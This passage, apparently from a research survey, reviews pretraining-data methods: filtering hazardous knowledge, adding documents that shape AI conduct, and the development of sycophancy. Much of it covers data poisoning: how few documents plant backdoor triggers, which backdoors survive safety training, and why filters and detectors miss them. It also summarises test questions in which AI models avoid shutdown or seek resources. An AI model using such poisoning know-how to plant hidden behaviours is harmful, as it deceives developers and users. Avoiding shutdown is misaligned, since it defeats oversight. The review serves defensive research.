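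Starting suppression after 60% of pretraining made the models somewhat harder to restore than starting from the beginning, but it did more damage to biology knowledge in the 521-million-parameter model. Token filtering, by contrast, lost most of its effect when it started late.

Glarou and Jaggi also compared DETER with their own version of token filtering. At one billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed 230,000 tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, while the DETER model needed 2.1 million. The token-filtered model had also lost more biology knowledge. But when they continued the attack to 16 million tokens and tested the models on medical questions, the two performed equally well. DETER's large advantage therefore applies to the early part of an attack and to predicting medical papers. All the treated models they checked were still worse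 than the unfiltered model at medical questions when they first matched it on those papers.

### Labels, cost and scale

| | Token filtering | Gradient masking | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Every token, with few errors or a very low threshold | Confident labels for part of the text | Documents, with very few errors in the suppression set |
| Added cost | A small classifier run over the corpus | 5% to 6% more computation | About 2% more computation, a third to a half more memory |
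| Fine-tuning needed, relative to RMU | 13 times | 7 times | 14 times |
| Largest model | 1.8 billion | 254 million | 1.03 billion |

The fine-tuning figures cannot be used to rank the methods. Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to an unfiltered model, whereas Glarou and Jaggi applied it to an already filtered one, which makes it a stronger baseline. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, token filtering needed only about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as RMU, rather than 13 times. They used a smaller model, a different training algorithm and a different share of filtered tokens, and any of these could account for the gap. They leave a comparison with gradient masking to future work.

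The scale figures are for models pretrained from scratch. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using gradient routing on models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Those experiments put the unwanted behaviour into small modules added to a frozen model, so they provide little evidence about confining knowledge during pretraining.

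Outsiders could repeat most of this work because FineWeb-Edu, the English children's stories, Wikipedia and the PubMed text used in the attacks are all public, and all three teams published code. An exact copy may not be possible, since some of the labels and all of the Spanish translations came from Claude models, which Anthropic may withdraw. Glarou and Jaggi labeled documents with an open-weight model, Qwen3. Their smallest model needed one processor and their largest five, while Rathi and Radford used eight for theirs. Testing these methods on hazardous subjects would be harder. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, and the *Deep Ignorance* models, which are large enough, were trained with only document filtering.

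## Training text that shapes a model's conduct

Filtering medicine or virology out of a corpus limits a model's knowledge, which is separate from how the model tends to act. Two models can have the same knowledge of phishing, yet one may decline to write a phishing email while the other writes it. Developers mostly try to shape this behavior in post-training, but pretraining text may also influence it, because it contains many examples of people and fictional machines behaving well and badly.

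Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that filtering text out of training data seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A November 2025 update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), gave examples of this difference, noting that filtering may prevent help with weapons but works less well for offensive text. Other researchers have tried to shape conduct by adding or rewriting text instead of removing it, sometimes with large effects.

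### Documents about how AI systems behave

Much of what people write about AI describes systems that deceive their users or resist shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* reports an experiment on whether training a model on such text makes it more likely to act that way. Researchers call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, because the model learns how people expect an AI assistant to behave and then behaves that way when it takes on that role.

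The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same amounts of text as in *Deep Ignorance*. Their reference model started from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained for that project. For a second model, the team searched the pretraining corpus for text about AI and for hostile portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. They replaced the matching text, 9.3% of the corpus, with repeated text from the remainder.

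Two more models were trained on the whole corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. In one set of documents, AI systems choose a harmful action in a high-stakes situation. In the other, they choose a responsible action in the same kind of situation, often after considering the harmful one. Six language models wrote the documents, which include news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The documents are public, but two of the six models are closed, so outsiders cannot trace everything that influenced the text.

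To measure misalignment, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The misaligned one would help with almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own values. The score is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. Choosing at random would give 50%.

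The invented documents match 2,671 of the questions, and the team held out the other 1,503. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices for each set. Before answering, the post-trained models received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Late" means that the invented documents appeared only in a final run of one billion tokens after midtraining, and made up half of that run.

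| Text about AI | Base model, matched | Base model, held out | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (reference) | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned documents late | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
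| Aligned documents late | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Aligned documents cut the base model's score from 45% to 9%. Misaligned documents throughout training raised it only to 51%, about what guessing would give, so this result alone is weak evidence that such text makes a model misaligned. Documents added late in training provide stronger evidence. With about a tenth as much invented text, misaligned documents raised the score to 73.5% and aligned ones lowered it to below 1%.

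All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, following Olmo 3's public recipe. The model trained on aligned documents stayed at 9%, while the reference model improved to 34%, so the gap between them shrank from about 36 points to 24. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended at 21%, better than the reference model. Li and colleagues similarly found that toxic text made models easier to detoxify. But the model trained on misaligned documents late ended at 43%, worse than the reference model, so the pattern isn't general. The team could not explain why the model trained on misaligned documents throughout became less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still training on them. They trained each model with only one seed, so chance is a possible explanation.

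Adding aligned documents throughout training lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45%. Scores on two of those tests, on science questions and physical common sense, fell by 11 points. The team calls the overall loss minor.

With the same instruction, the released OLMo 2 7B model chose the misaligned action on 7.7% of the matched questions and Olmo 3 7B on 13.3%, though neither was trained on these documents. Both had much more training, so they are not reference models, but their scores show that a model can score near 9% without specially written training text.

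### How closely the test resembled the documents

The team generated the documents from the test. For each matched question, it produced about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which the system takes the misaligned one. A low score on these questions may therefore show only that the model knows the answer from seeing it many times in training.

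The held-out questions are the better test, and the score on them fell from 40% to 6%, so the model did more than recall particular answers. But a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option form and on the same themes, such as deception and power-seeking. A model could do well on both sets by learning that the AI in this kind of story picks the option that respects human oversight.

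In another trial, the team replaced the scenario documents with 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. The stories improved the scores far less than the scenario documents had. The team thinks the scenario documents may have worked mainly because they resemble the test, although the stories may also have helped less because much of their text is plot and setting.

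The aligned documents also made little difference on a Big Five personality test and did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of unsafe example makes it misbehave in many unrelated situations. The evidence suggests that the documents taught the models which choice an AI assistant should make in a recognisable type of dilemma. Nobody has shown that the models would make that choice during a long task with real tools, which models of this size cannot carry out.

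### Rewriting unsafe text and commenting on it

Unsafe text already in a corpus can also be used to teach a model safe conduct. *Safety Pretraining* rephrased harmful web text to explain its danger and turned the worst documents into short exchanges in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a refusal with reasons. It also inserted a marker for unsafe content at about one in twenty positions in harmful documents.

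The marker gives the developer a way to control the finished model. An accompanying generation method, SafeBeam, keeps ten candidate continuations of a text and repeatedly drops the half for which the model assigns the highest probability to the marker coming next. Like the steering that Li and colleagues used against toxicity, SafeBeam works only while someone applies it.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added another model's comments to training documents without changing the original text. They scored the documents in 500 billion tokens of Dolma 3 with the classifier from *Safety Pretraining*. They then selected every harmful document and an equal amount of harmless text, together about a tenth of all documents. At a random point in each selected document, they inserted a comment of about 53 tokens in which the other model judges the preceding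 text by a constitution, a written set of principles. The comments are in the first person and cite the constitution's articles. Each follows a marker that later opens the assistant's turns in conversation, so that the model can connect the voice in the comments with its future role. The comments added only 0.55% to the training text.

Writing the comments in the first person seems to matter. In trials with 1.7-billion-parameter models, those trained on third-person comments or plain summaries followed the constitution about as well as an ordinary model. This suggests that a model can learn judgements about a text without applying them to itself.

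The improvement on moral dilemmas appeared only when Minder and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on answers written in the same voice as the comments. To check whether the fine-tuning alone had supplied the values, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model pretrained with comments still cited that article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model pretrained without comments never did.

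Minder and colleagues also compared the *Safety Pretraining* model, SafeLM, with their own small models. Fewer attacks succeeded on SafeLM, which was trained on ten times as much text, but it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 14% to 17% for their models. When they replaced its post-training with their own, it refused 17.3% of harmless prompts, but more attacks succeeded. Some of SafeLM's resistance therefore seems to have come from a general tendency to refuse.

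### Early or late in training

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compares different starting points for safety interventions in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. The team introduced the methods from *Safety Pretraining* at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Until then, the models trained only on text rated safe. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

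With ordinary generation, harmful prompts succeeded least often against the base models that started at 20% or 60%, and most often against the one trained only on safe text. The team then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals. After fine-tuning, the model that started at 20% had the lowest attack success rate, and the one that started immediately also did well. With SafeBeam, the immediate start was best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker means. The paper's overall recommendation to start between 20% and 60% therefore fits the models before fine-tuning better than after it.

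Models that start training on safety text earlier also train on more of it, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. The team notes that the models with the most safety text were not consistently the safest. The margins of error for attack success reflect only variation across repeated samples from the same models, not how much results would differ between identical training runs.

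Minder and colleagues controlled the quantity better by training one version of their model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on exactly the same comments during midtraining only. They tested the models on AIRiskDilemmas, a set of two-choice moral dilemmas that the constitution was not written to address. With 3 billion parameters, the model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. With 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth as much text, the gap was only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues conclude that early comments matter more as training grows, although they compared only two sizes. Late comments worked as well as early ones against jailbreaks, or slightly better.

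These results seem to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where a little text added late in training had about as much effect as ten times more text spread over the whole run. Differences between the tests may explain this. The late documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described situations very close to the test questions, and recent training text strongly affects a base model's predictions. Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that were less similar to the training text.

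Refusals depend more clearly on the last text in a model's pretraining. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, taken after 49 billion tokens of training. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source: two kinds of web text, writing about values and AI governance, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers. All six copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same DPO training, which rewarded helpful answers.

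After supervised fine-tuning, the copies behaved almost identically. Refusal accuracy, the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, then fell during DPO. Lu and colleagues measured this loss, which they call erosion, as

E = R(before DPO) − R(after DPO),

where R is refusal accuracy. The copy that had last read ordinary web text lost 32.2 points, and the one that had last read safety text lost 24.0. The difference of 8.2 points is an average over three benchmarks and three seeds for post-training, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Mathematics and filtered web text gave no protection, and the writing about values gave little, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

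The order of the training text mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same filtered web text and the same safety text, in opposite orders. Refusal accuracy on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell 2.6 points for the copy trained on the safety text last and 12.7 points for the copy trained on it first. The protection also appeared when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, and in a Pythia model of similar size.

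The effect depends on the size of the last window relative to the earlier training. It was 9.1 points when the safety text equalled 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, where results varied widely between seeds, and about 0.5 points at the end of OLMo 2's pretraining. If the effect depends on the percentage, a developer would need roughly 40 billion tokens of safety text to get the full effect in a finished model of this kind. The safety text did more to preserve the model's habit of refusing than to improve its judgement about what to refuse. The protected copy also refused more harmless prompts, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the copies' answers were.

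None of this kept later training from weakening refusals. When Minder and colleagues continued training their finished models on 60,000 chemistry teaching examples, the share of plain harmful requests the models complied with rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, whether or not their pretraining data had included comments. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%. The models pretrained with early comments still did better than the others on the moral dilemmas.

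### When models learn to give way

Researchers chose to instil the conduct in these experiments, but sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion without new evidence, is a fault most developers want to avoid. People usually blame post-training for it because raters reward agreement. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed it through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 lines of development in ten model families, including Olmo 3, Apertus and K2 Horizon.

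They used 240 short accounts of an action, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a severe allergy. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint had the same position to defend. The user then stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Capitulation is

½ Σ [P(change of verdict after an opposing opinion) − P(change of verdict after a neutral remark)],

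summed over the two possible first answers. The neutral remark is an important control, because some checkpoints abandon their first answer almost half the time without any pressure.

In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduces text containing instructions. K2 Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model already capitulated at its first measured checkpoint. In the first version of Apertus 8B, capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 of the lines, post-training changed capitulation by a median of 0.11, up in some and down in others. Preference training therefore cannot be the only source of sycophancy in most of these models.

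Huang and Cai studied released models without retraining them, so they cannot say which part of the training caused a change. Olmo 3's midtraining text differs from its pretraining text in several ways besides the instructions. The sudden rise also appears only when the prompt uses plain labels for the speakers. In the normal chat format, the earlier checkpoints failed a basic comprehension check, so there is no reliable baseline.

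The questions on which a model gave in to pressure depended on its post-training. Huang and Cai tested how well earlier checkpoints predicted these questions for a released model, after accounting for its answers without pressure. The base model added almost nothing to the prediction. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, Ai2's post-trained model based on Llama 3.1, the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. A different model built on the same Llama base removed only 19%. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore have similar average sycophancy but fail on different questions, so an auditor cannot assume they share weak points.

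### Filtering text to change conduct

Three of these experiments included a model whose only treatment was filtering, so they directly test the claim by Bengio and colleagues. Deleting text about AI reduced misaligned choices in the base model from 45% to 31%, but after post-training the filtered model was only six points better than the reference model on the matched questions and eight points better on the held-out ones. In the timing experiment, training only on safe text produced the least safe base model. The filtered model that Minder and colleagues trained learned nothing from harmful documents, yet it resisted jailbreaks less well than every model with comments and showed none of the improvement on moral dilemmas. All three results support the claim if it is limited to removing text.

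*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic and describes pretraining data as a source of strong safeguards against both harmful abilities and harmful tendencies. It cites *Alignment Pretraining* and *Safety Pretraining* as well as *Deep Ignorance*, so its claim covers adding and rewriting text as well as filtering it. The two positions are compatible because the larger effects on conduct came from giving models examples of good behaviour, while the filtered biology models lacked knowledge that had been removed from their training data.

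The difference between knowledge and conduct may not be the whole explanation. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering has produced more durable safeguards for entire fields of science or engineering, but not for niche scientific topics, which are also knowledge. Most comparisons change both the target and the breadth of the filter, since a filter for virology removes a whole field while a filter for abuse removes a manner of writing. Removing AI text is a partial exception, since it took out almost a tenth of the corpus to change conduct and had a moderate effect. A cleaner test would compare broad and narrow filters for both knowledge and conduct in otherwise identical models.

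Filtering training data is difficult in computer security because finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or repair it. *Open Technical Problems* leaves unresolved whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also weakening defence.

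## Poisoned training documents and whether outsiders can detect them

Researchers chose what went into the corpus in the experiments on toxic text, virology and AI scenarios, but when a developer trains on the public web, anyone who can publish a page can influence what the corpus contains. Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of text in a training corpus to change how the resulting model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or feature, called the trigger. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Poisoning can also change a model's answers for every user without a trigger, for example by making it favour one company's products.

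To find out how much poisoned text is enough, an experimenter has to control the whole corpus, so as to know how many poisoned documents the model saw and how much clean text surrounded them. The experimenter also needs a reference model. Researchers working with open-weight models usually add the poison during fine-tuning instead. This concentrates it at the end of training, whereas a real attacker would scatter a few documents among billions.

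### Four planted behaviours

The first direct test used Ai2's published code and data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of Dolma, about 5% of a full OLMo run. They replaced 0.1% of the tokens with poisoned documents at random positions. They assumed an attacker who did not know the model's design, could not choose when the documents appeared in training and had no influence on post-training. They then post-trained every model with supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, followed by DPO. They called an attack persistent if the post-trained model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

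| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Persisted, and larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

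Without the trigger, models poisoned with the gibberish backdoor gave answers as fluent as those of clean models, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would have had little chance of noticing the backdoor.

To test the last behaviour, Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, poisoned the corpus with 40 questions about each pair, and tested the models on ten other questions about it. The bias carried over to the new wordings, but the experiment does not show whether it would spread to related topics. The researchers measured which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability to, which is a weaker test than reading what it writes.

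The third row is good news for developers, but the trigger still changed the poisoned models' answers to harmful requests, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models, trained on a twentieth of the usual data, were too weak to learn the full pattern. If so, a better model might learn it.

They then reduced the dose of the gibberish attack in tenfold steps, and it still survived post-training at 0.001% of tokens, or one million tokens in their corpus. They estimate that an attacker could poison 0.27% of OLMo's original training data through Wikipedia alone, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data and 6.5% of Wikipedia's text is open to well-timed edits. But according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a more recent corpus, which would cut the attacker's share to about 0.004%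 of documents.

### A fixed number of documents

All of these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the share and the amount of poisoned text always changed together. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, which makes them harder to poison if an attack needs a fixed share of that text, but not if it needs a fixed number of documents.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each corpus, designed to plant a backdoor that triggers gibberish output, and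 trained every combination with three seeds, for 72 models in total.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, taking hold at a similar point in training. Success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which reflects how improbable each token is. A rise of 50 indicates visibly degraded text, and the successful attacks ended with rises above 200.

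The share of poisoned text follows from the size of the model. For N poisoned documents averaging L tokens, and a model with P parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter,

share = (N × L) / (20 × P).

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed number of documents with the number an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the corpus, the share Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments.

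| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

In a training run as long as Olmo 3's (5.9 trillion tokens), the same 250 documents would make up about one in every 14 million tokens. Nobody has shown that the attack works at that low a concentration, since the largest model in the experiment was trained on less than a twentieth as much text.

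In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training EleutherAI's fully open 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. EleutherAI had also published the state of the training algorithm at that point, so they could continue the run almost exactly as it had gone, but with added poisoned text that taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was that the model needed more examples when many of them fell into the same training step, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

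"Near-constant" does allow for some growth. When they poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B, the formula that best fitted the success rate was

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples and β the number of poisoned ones. To keep the success rate the same while n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, β has to rise by only three or four. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one describes the range they tested and should not be used for prediction far beyond it.

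A fixed count is enough to plant a narrow behaviour, but damage to a model's general quality does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained OLMo-style models on corpora with different shares ε of corrupted tokens and compared each with a matched clean model. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

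Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

with an exponent a that is not a whole number and changes with model size and training time. This surprised them, because simple theories predict an exponent of 2. At the weights that suit clean text best, the loss is flat in every direction, so a shift proportional to ε should raise it only in proportion to ε². They attribute the difference to rare but informative examples in the training text, though for real language models this explanation is still a hypothesis. They used larger doses than the backdoor studies and did not test for backdoors. A developer who sees no loss of quality therefore has no evidence that a corpus is free of them.

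### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In one run, they trained a nearly finished Pythia model on purely poisoned text for five of its 143,000 steps. The backdoor still partly worked after the remaining steps on clean text, and scores on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one point.

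Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much better. German answers stood in for harmful ones in this experiment, so the researchers simulated safety training with up to 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. This almost removed the backdoor from the Pythia model, whether or not they had first trained it to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, but not to zero.

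This test favours the defender, because the corrective examples dealt with the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to correct. Whether the training covers the planted behaviour may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about persistence. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues it overwrote the backdoor that made models comply with them. It did not cover gibberish, leaked prompts or printer brands, and those behaviours survived. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 pretrained models through realistic post-training, so it is still unknown whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents would reach users. They also cite earlier work in which backdoors persisted more often in larger models, although the researchers in that work inserted them after pretraining.

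### Finding the planted documents

Outsiders can search an open corpus for poisoned documents, but these may be hard to find. If 250 of the 9.7 billion web documents behind Dolma 3 were poisoned, they would make up about one in 39 million. A detector that caught all 250 but wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would also produce about 9.7 million false alarms. Searching for exact text helps only when the auditor already knows some of the poisoned documents' wording.

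Careful attackers can make the search harder still. Zingg and colleagues review attacks in which the text that teaches the behaviour never appears literally in the corpus, and others that encrypt the planted ability until a trigger unlocks it. They also cite a theoretical result that an attacker can plant a backdoor that is provably undetectable even with full access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues expect quality filters to catch some gibberish and toxicity filters some harmful answers, but they think documents that promote a product or teach a model to repeat its prompt would pass most filters because they are ordinary English. An attacker who has read a published filter can also write text to get past it. Still, in the earlier test on web pages with planted comments, the Dolma 3 filters let through only 5.5%, so an attacker would need about 18 times as many pages as without them.

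Outsiders can also examine the finished model. Some detectors use only its answers and others use its weights. Zingg and colleagues report that both kinds can work but often fail when the poisoning has no trigger. Even if poisoning were confirmed, that would not settle who was to blame, since a developer can say that the poisoned page was already on the web.

### The comparison with open-source software

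Zingg and colleagues argue against an analogy that supporters of open models often draw with software, where anyone can read the code and many readers are expected to find the faults. They compare software and language models by what a user has to take on trust, what the user can check, and what a dishonest developer would have to hide.

| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
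|---|---|---|---|
| Taken on trust | Everything, including that the provider serves the advertised model | That the weights came from the published data and code, and that the data hides no backdoor | Little in principle; in practice, the build tools and the quality of public review |
| Checks available to a user | Questions to the model and repeated benchmarks | Those, plus inspection of data, code and weights, and retraining of small parts | Code review, testing, and rebuilding the program for comparison |
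| What a dishonest developer must do | Keep the service looking normal and pass any required audits | Also hide the changes in published data, code or weights | Make malicious code look harmless to reviewers |

The biggest difference from ordinary software is that a language model usually can't be rebuilt exactly. Programmers increasingly set up their software so that anyone who compiles the source code gets a bit-for-bit copy of the released program. Training a language model twice on the same data with the same code normally gives different weights, and few organisations could pay for the second run anyway. An outsider who reads every document in a published corpus would therefore still not know whether the developer also trained on a few hundred others. Zingg and colleagues point out that this also weakens official audits, because a regulator could approve data that the developer had never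 used, and the approval would create unwarranted trust.

Training data lacks the clear link to a model's behaviour that a line of code has to what a program does. This makes planted text harder to recognise than malicious code, but it also makes the effects of poisoning harder for the attacker to predict.

Openness also creates risks. Attackers can study a model's weights to design jailbreaks, some of which also work on other models. They can search the training data for languages that the safety examples barely cover and write attacks in those languages. When someone finds a weakness, retraining is the only dependable fix, because fine-tuning and unlearning sometimes only hide the fault. Users of most software install security updates to protect themselves, but someone who wants a model to help plan an attack on others has good reason to keep the faulty version.

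Zingg and colleagues make a strong security case against open weights, since most of the harm they describe comes from people downloading and altering a model. Their case against open data is weaker. They mainly describe it as saving attackers effort and exposing developers to legal risk, and they ask others to measure how much each part of openness adds to the danger.

### Tying weights to data

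An auditor can repeat part of the published training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. With ordinary code, the two will differ slightly even if the developer was honest, so a small dishonest change could pass as noise.

The noise comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, and over many training steps these differences produce different weights.

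Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn removed this source of disagreement in *OPEN-1B*. They wrote a software library that forces every type of processor to add numbers in the same order and round them in the same way, and they made the order of the training text independent of the number of machines. They trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model this way and published the pretraining data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer and check whether the result matches the published record exactly. Nobody could replay the whole run on one machine, so they propose that many volunteers each certify a few steps.

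Coverage matters a great deal in such a scheme. Suppose a developer secretly altered k steps and auditors replay a random fraction f of all steps. The chance that they miss every altered step is

(1 − f)^k.

If 250 undisclosed documents were spread across 250 different training steps, replaying 1% of the run would have an 8% chance of missing them all. If the developer put them all in five steps, as in the Pythia test, that chance would rise to 95%. Replaying the whole run removes this risk.

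Earlier methods needed less computation. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the proof of training data, a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. The developer commits to a random seed in advance. Models briefly overfit text they have just seen, and the verifier uses this to test whether a document was part of the training data. The procedure caught every attack known from earlier research on such proofs. Donaghy and colleagues object that a probabilistic check could still miss the few documents a backdoor needs. Exact replay has drawbacks too, though. *OVIG* (2026) describes it as difficult to combine with the optimised software that developers use for large models, and Zingg and colleagues consider it too slow for the largest models and too demanding for the verifier.

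Attested training uses special hardware instead of repeating the training run. The developer runs the training code in a sealed part of the processor, which records what code it loaded and signs that record with a key certified by the manufacturer. The code adds fingerprints of the data it read and the weights it produced, which users can compare with the published files. Users then have to trust the manufacturer and the security of its chips, rather than the developer's account of the training run. So far this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning. The public can use it fully only when the data, code and weights are all available, so open data would be much stronger evidence if attested training became practical for large models.

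Both approaches establish which documents a model was trained on, but not whether those documents are safe. If an attacker had planted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus, a perfect audit would confirm that the model had trained on them without revealing that they were poisoned.

### What open data is still good for

Zingg and colleagues accept that open models support research, including work on better filters. The evidence on poisoning also came from open access, since Zhang and colleagues needed OLMo's code and Dolma, and Souly and colleagues needed Pythia's checkpoints. Neither group had to trust every detail of Ai2's or EleutherAI's account of its training, because they planted the documents themselves and compared the results with models they had not poisoned.

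Researchers could also use open corpora to test detectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to large training runs at several doses, then check which ones survive to the end of training. Because researchers would know where the planted documents are, they could count how many a detector misses, which they cannot do when someone else has secretly poisoned the corpus.

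## Unlearning when the number of exposures is known

A developer who finds poisoned, private or hazardous documents in a corpus after training can delete them and retrain the model, but that costs about as much as the first training run. Unlearning researchers look for a cheaper way to get the same result by changing the trained model. The difficulty depends partly on how often the material appeared in training, which outsiders can estimate only when the corpus is open.

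### What unlearning should achieve

Let A(D) be the model that a training procedure A produces from a corpus D. Someone wants the developer to remove the influence of one part of D, the forget set F. The ideal result is A(D \ F), the model that the same procedure would have produced from everything except F. An unlearning method U starts from the finished model and usually also uses a retain set R, a sample of the data whose influence the model should keep. Its goal is

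U(A(D), F, R) ≈ A(D \ F).

The sign ≈ means "behaves like", since the weights differ from run to run. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) add in *LUME* that the computation should be proportional to the size of F, since otherwise the developer might as well retrain.

A(D \ F) is a reference model, but hardly anyone can afford to train it at ordinary model sizes. Researchers instead check that the unlearned model no longer answers questions about F and still does well at everything else. A model can pass these checks without meeting the definition. For example, a model that had never read which city is the capital of Slovakia would probably guess a wrong city. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" also fails to name Bratislava, but it behaves differently from the reference model and may still contain the fact.

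### The main methods

Most unlearning methods continue training for a short time with a different objective. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x. Ordinary training minimises −log π(y | x), which falls as the right answer becomes more probable. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and minimises

L_GA = log π(y | x), averaged over the forget set.

This quantity has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making the answer even less probable, and the changes soon damage unrelated abilities.

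Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight α:

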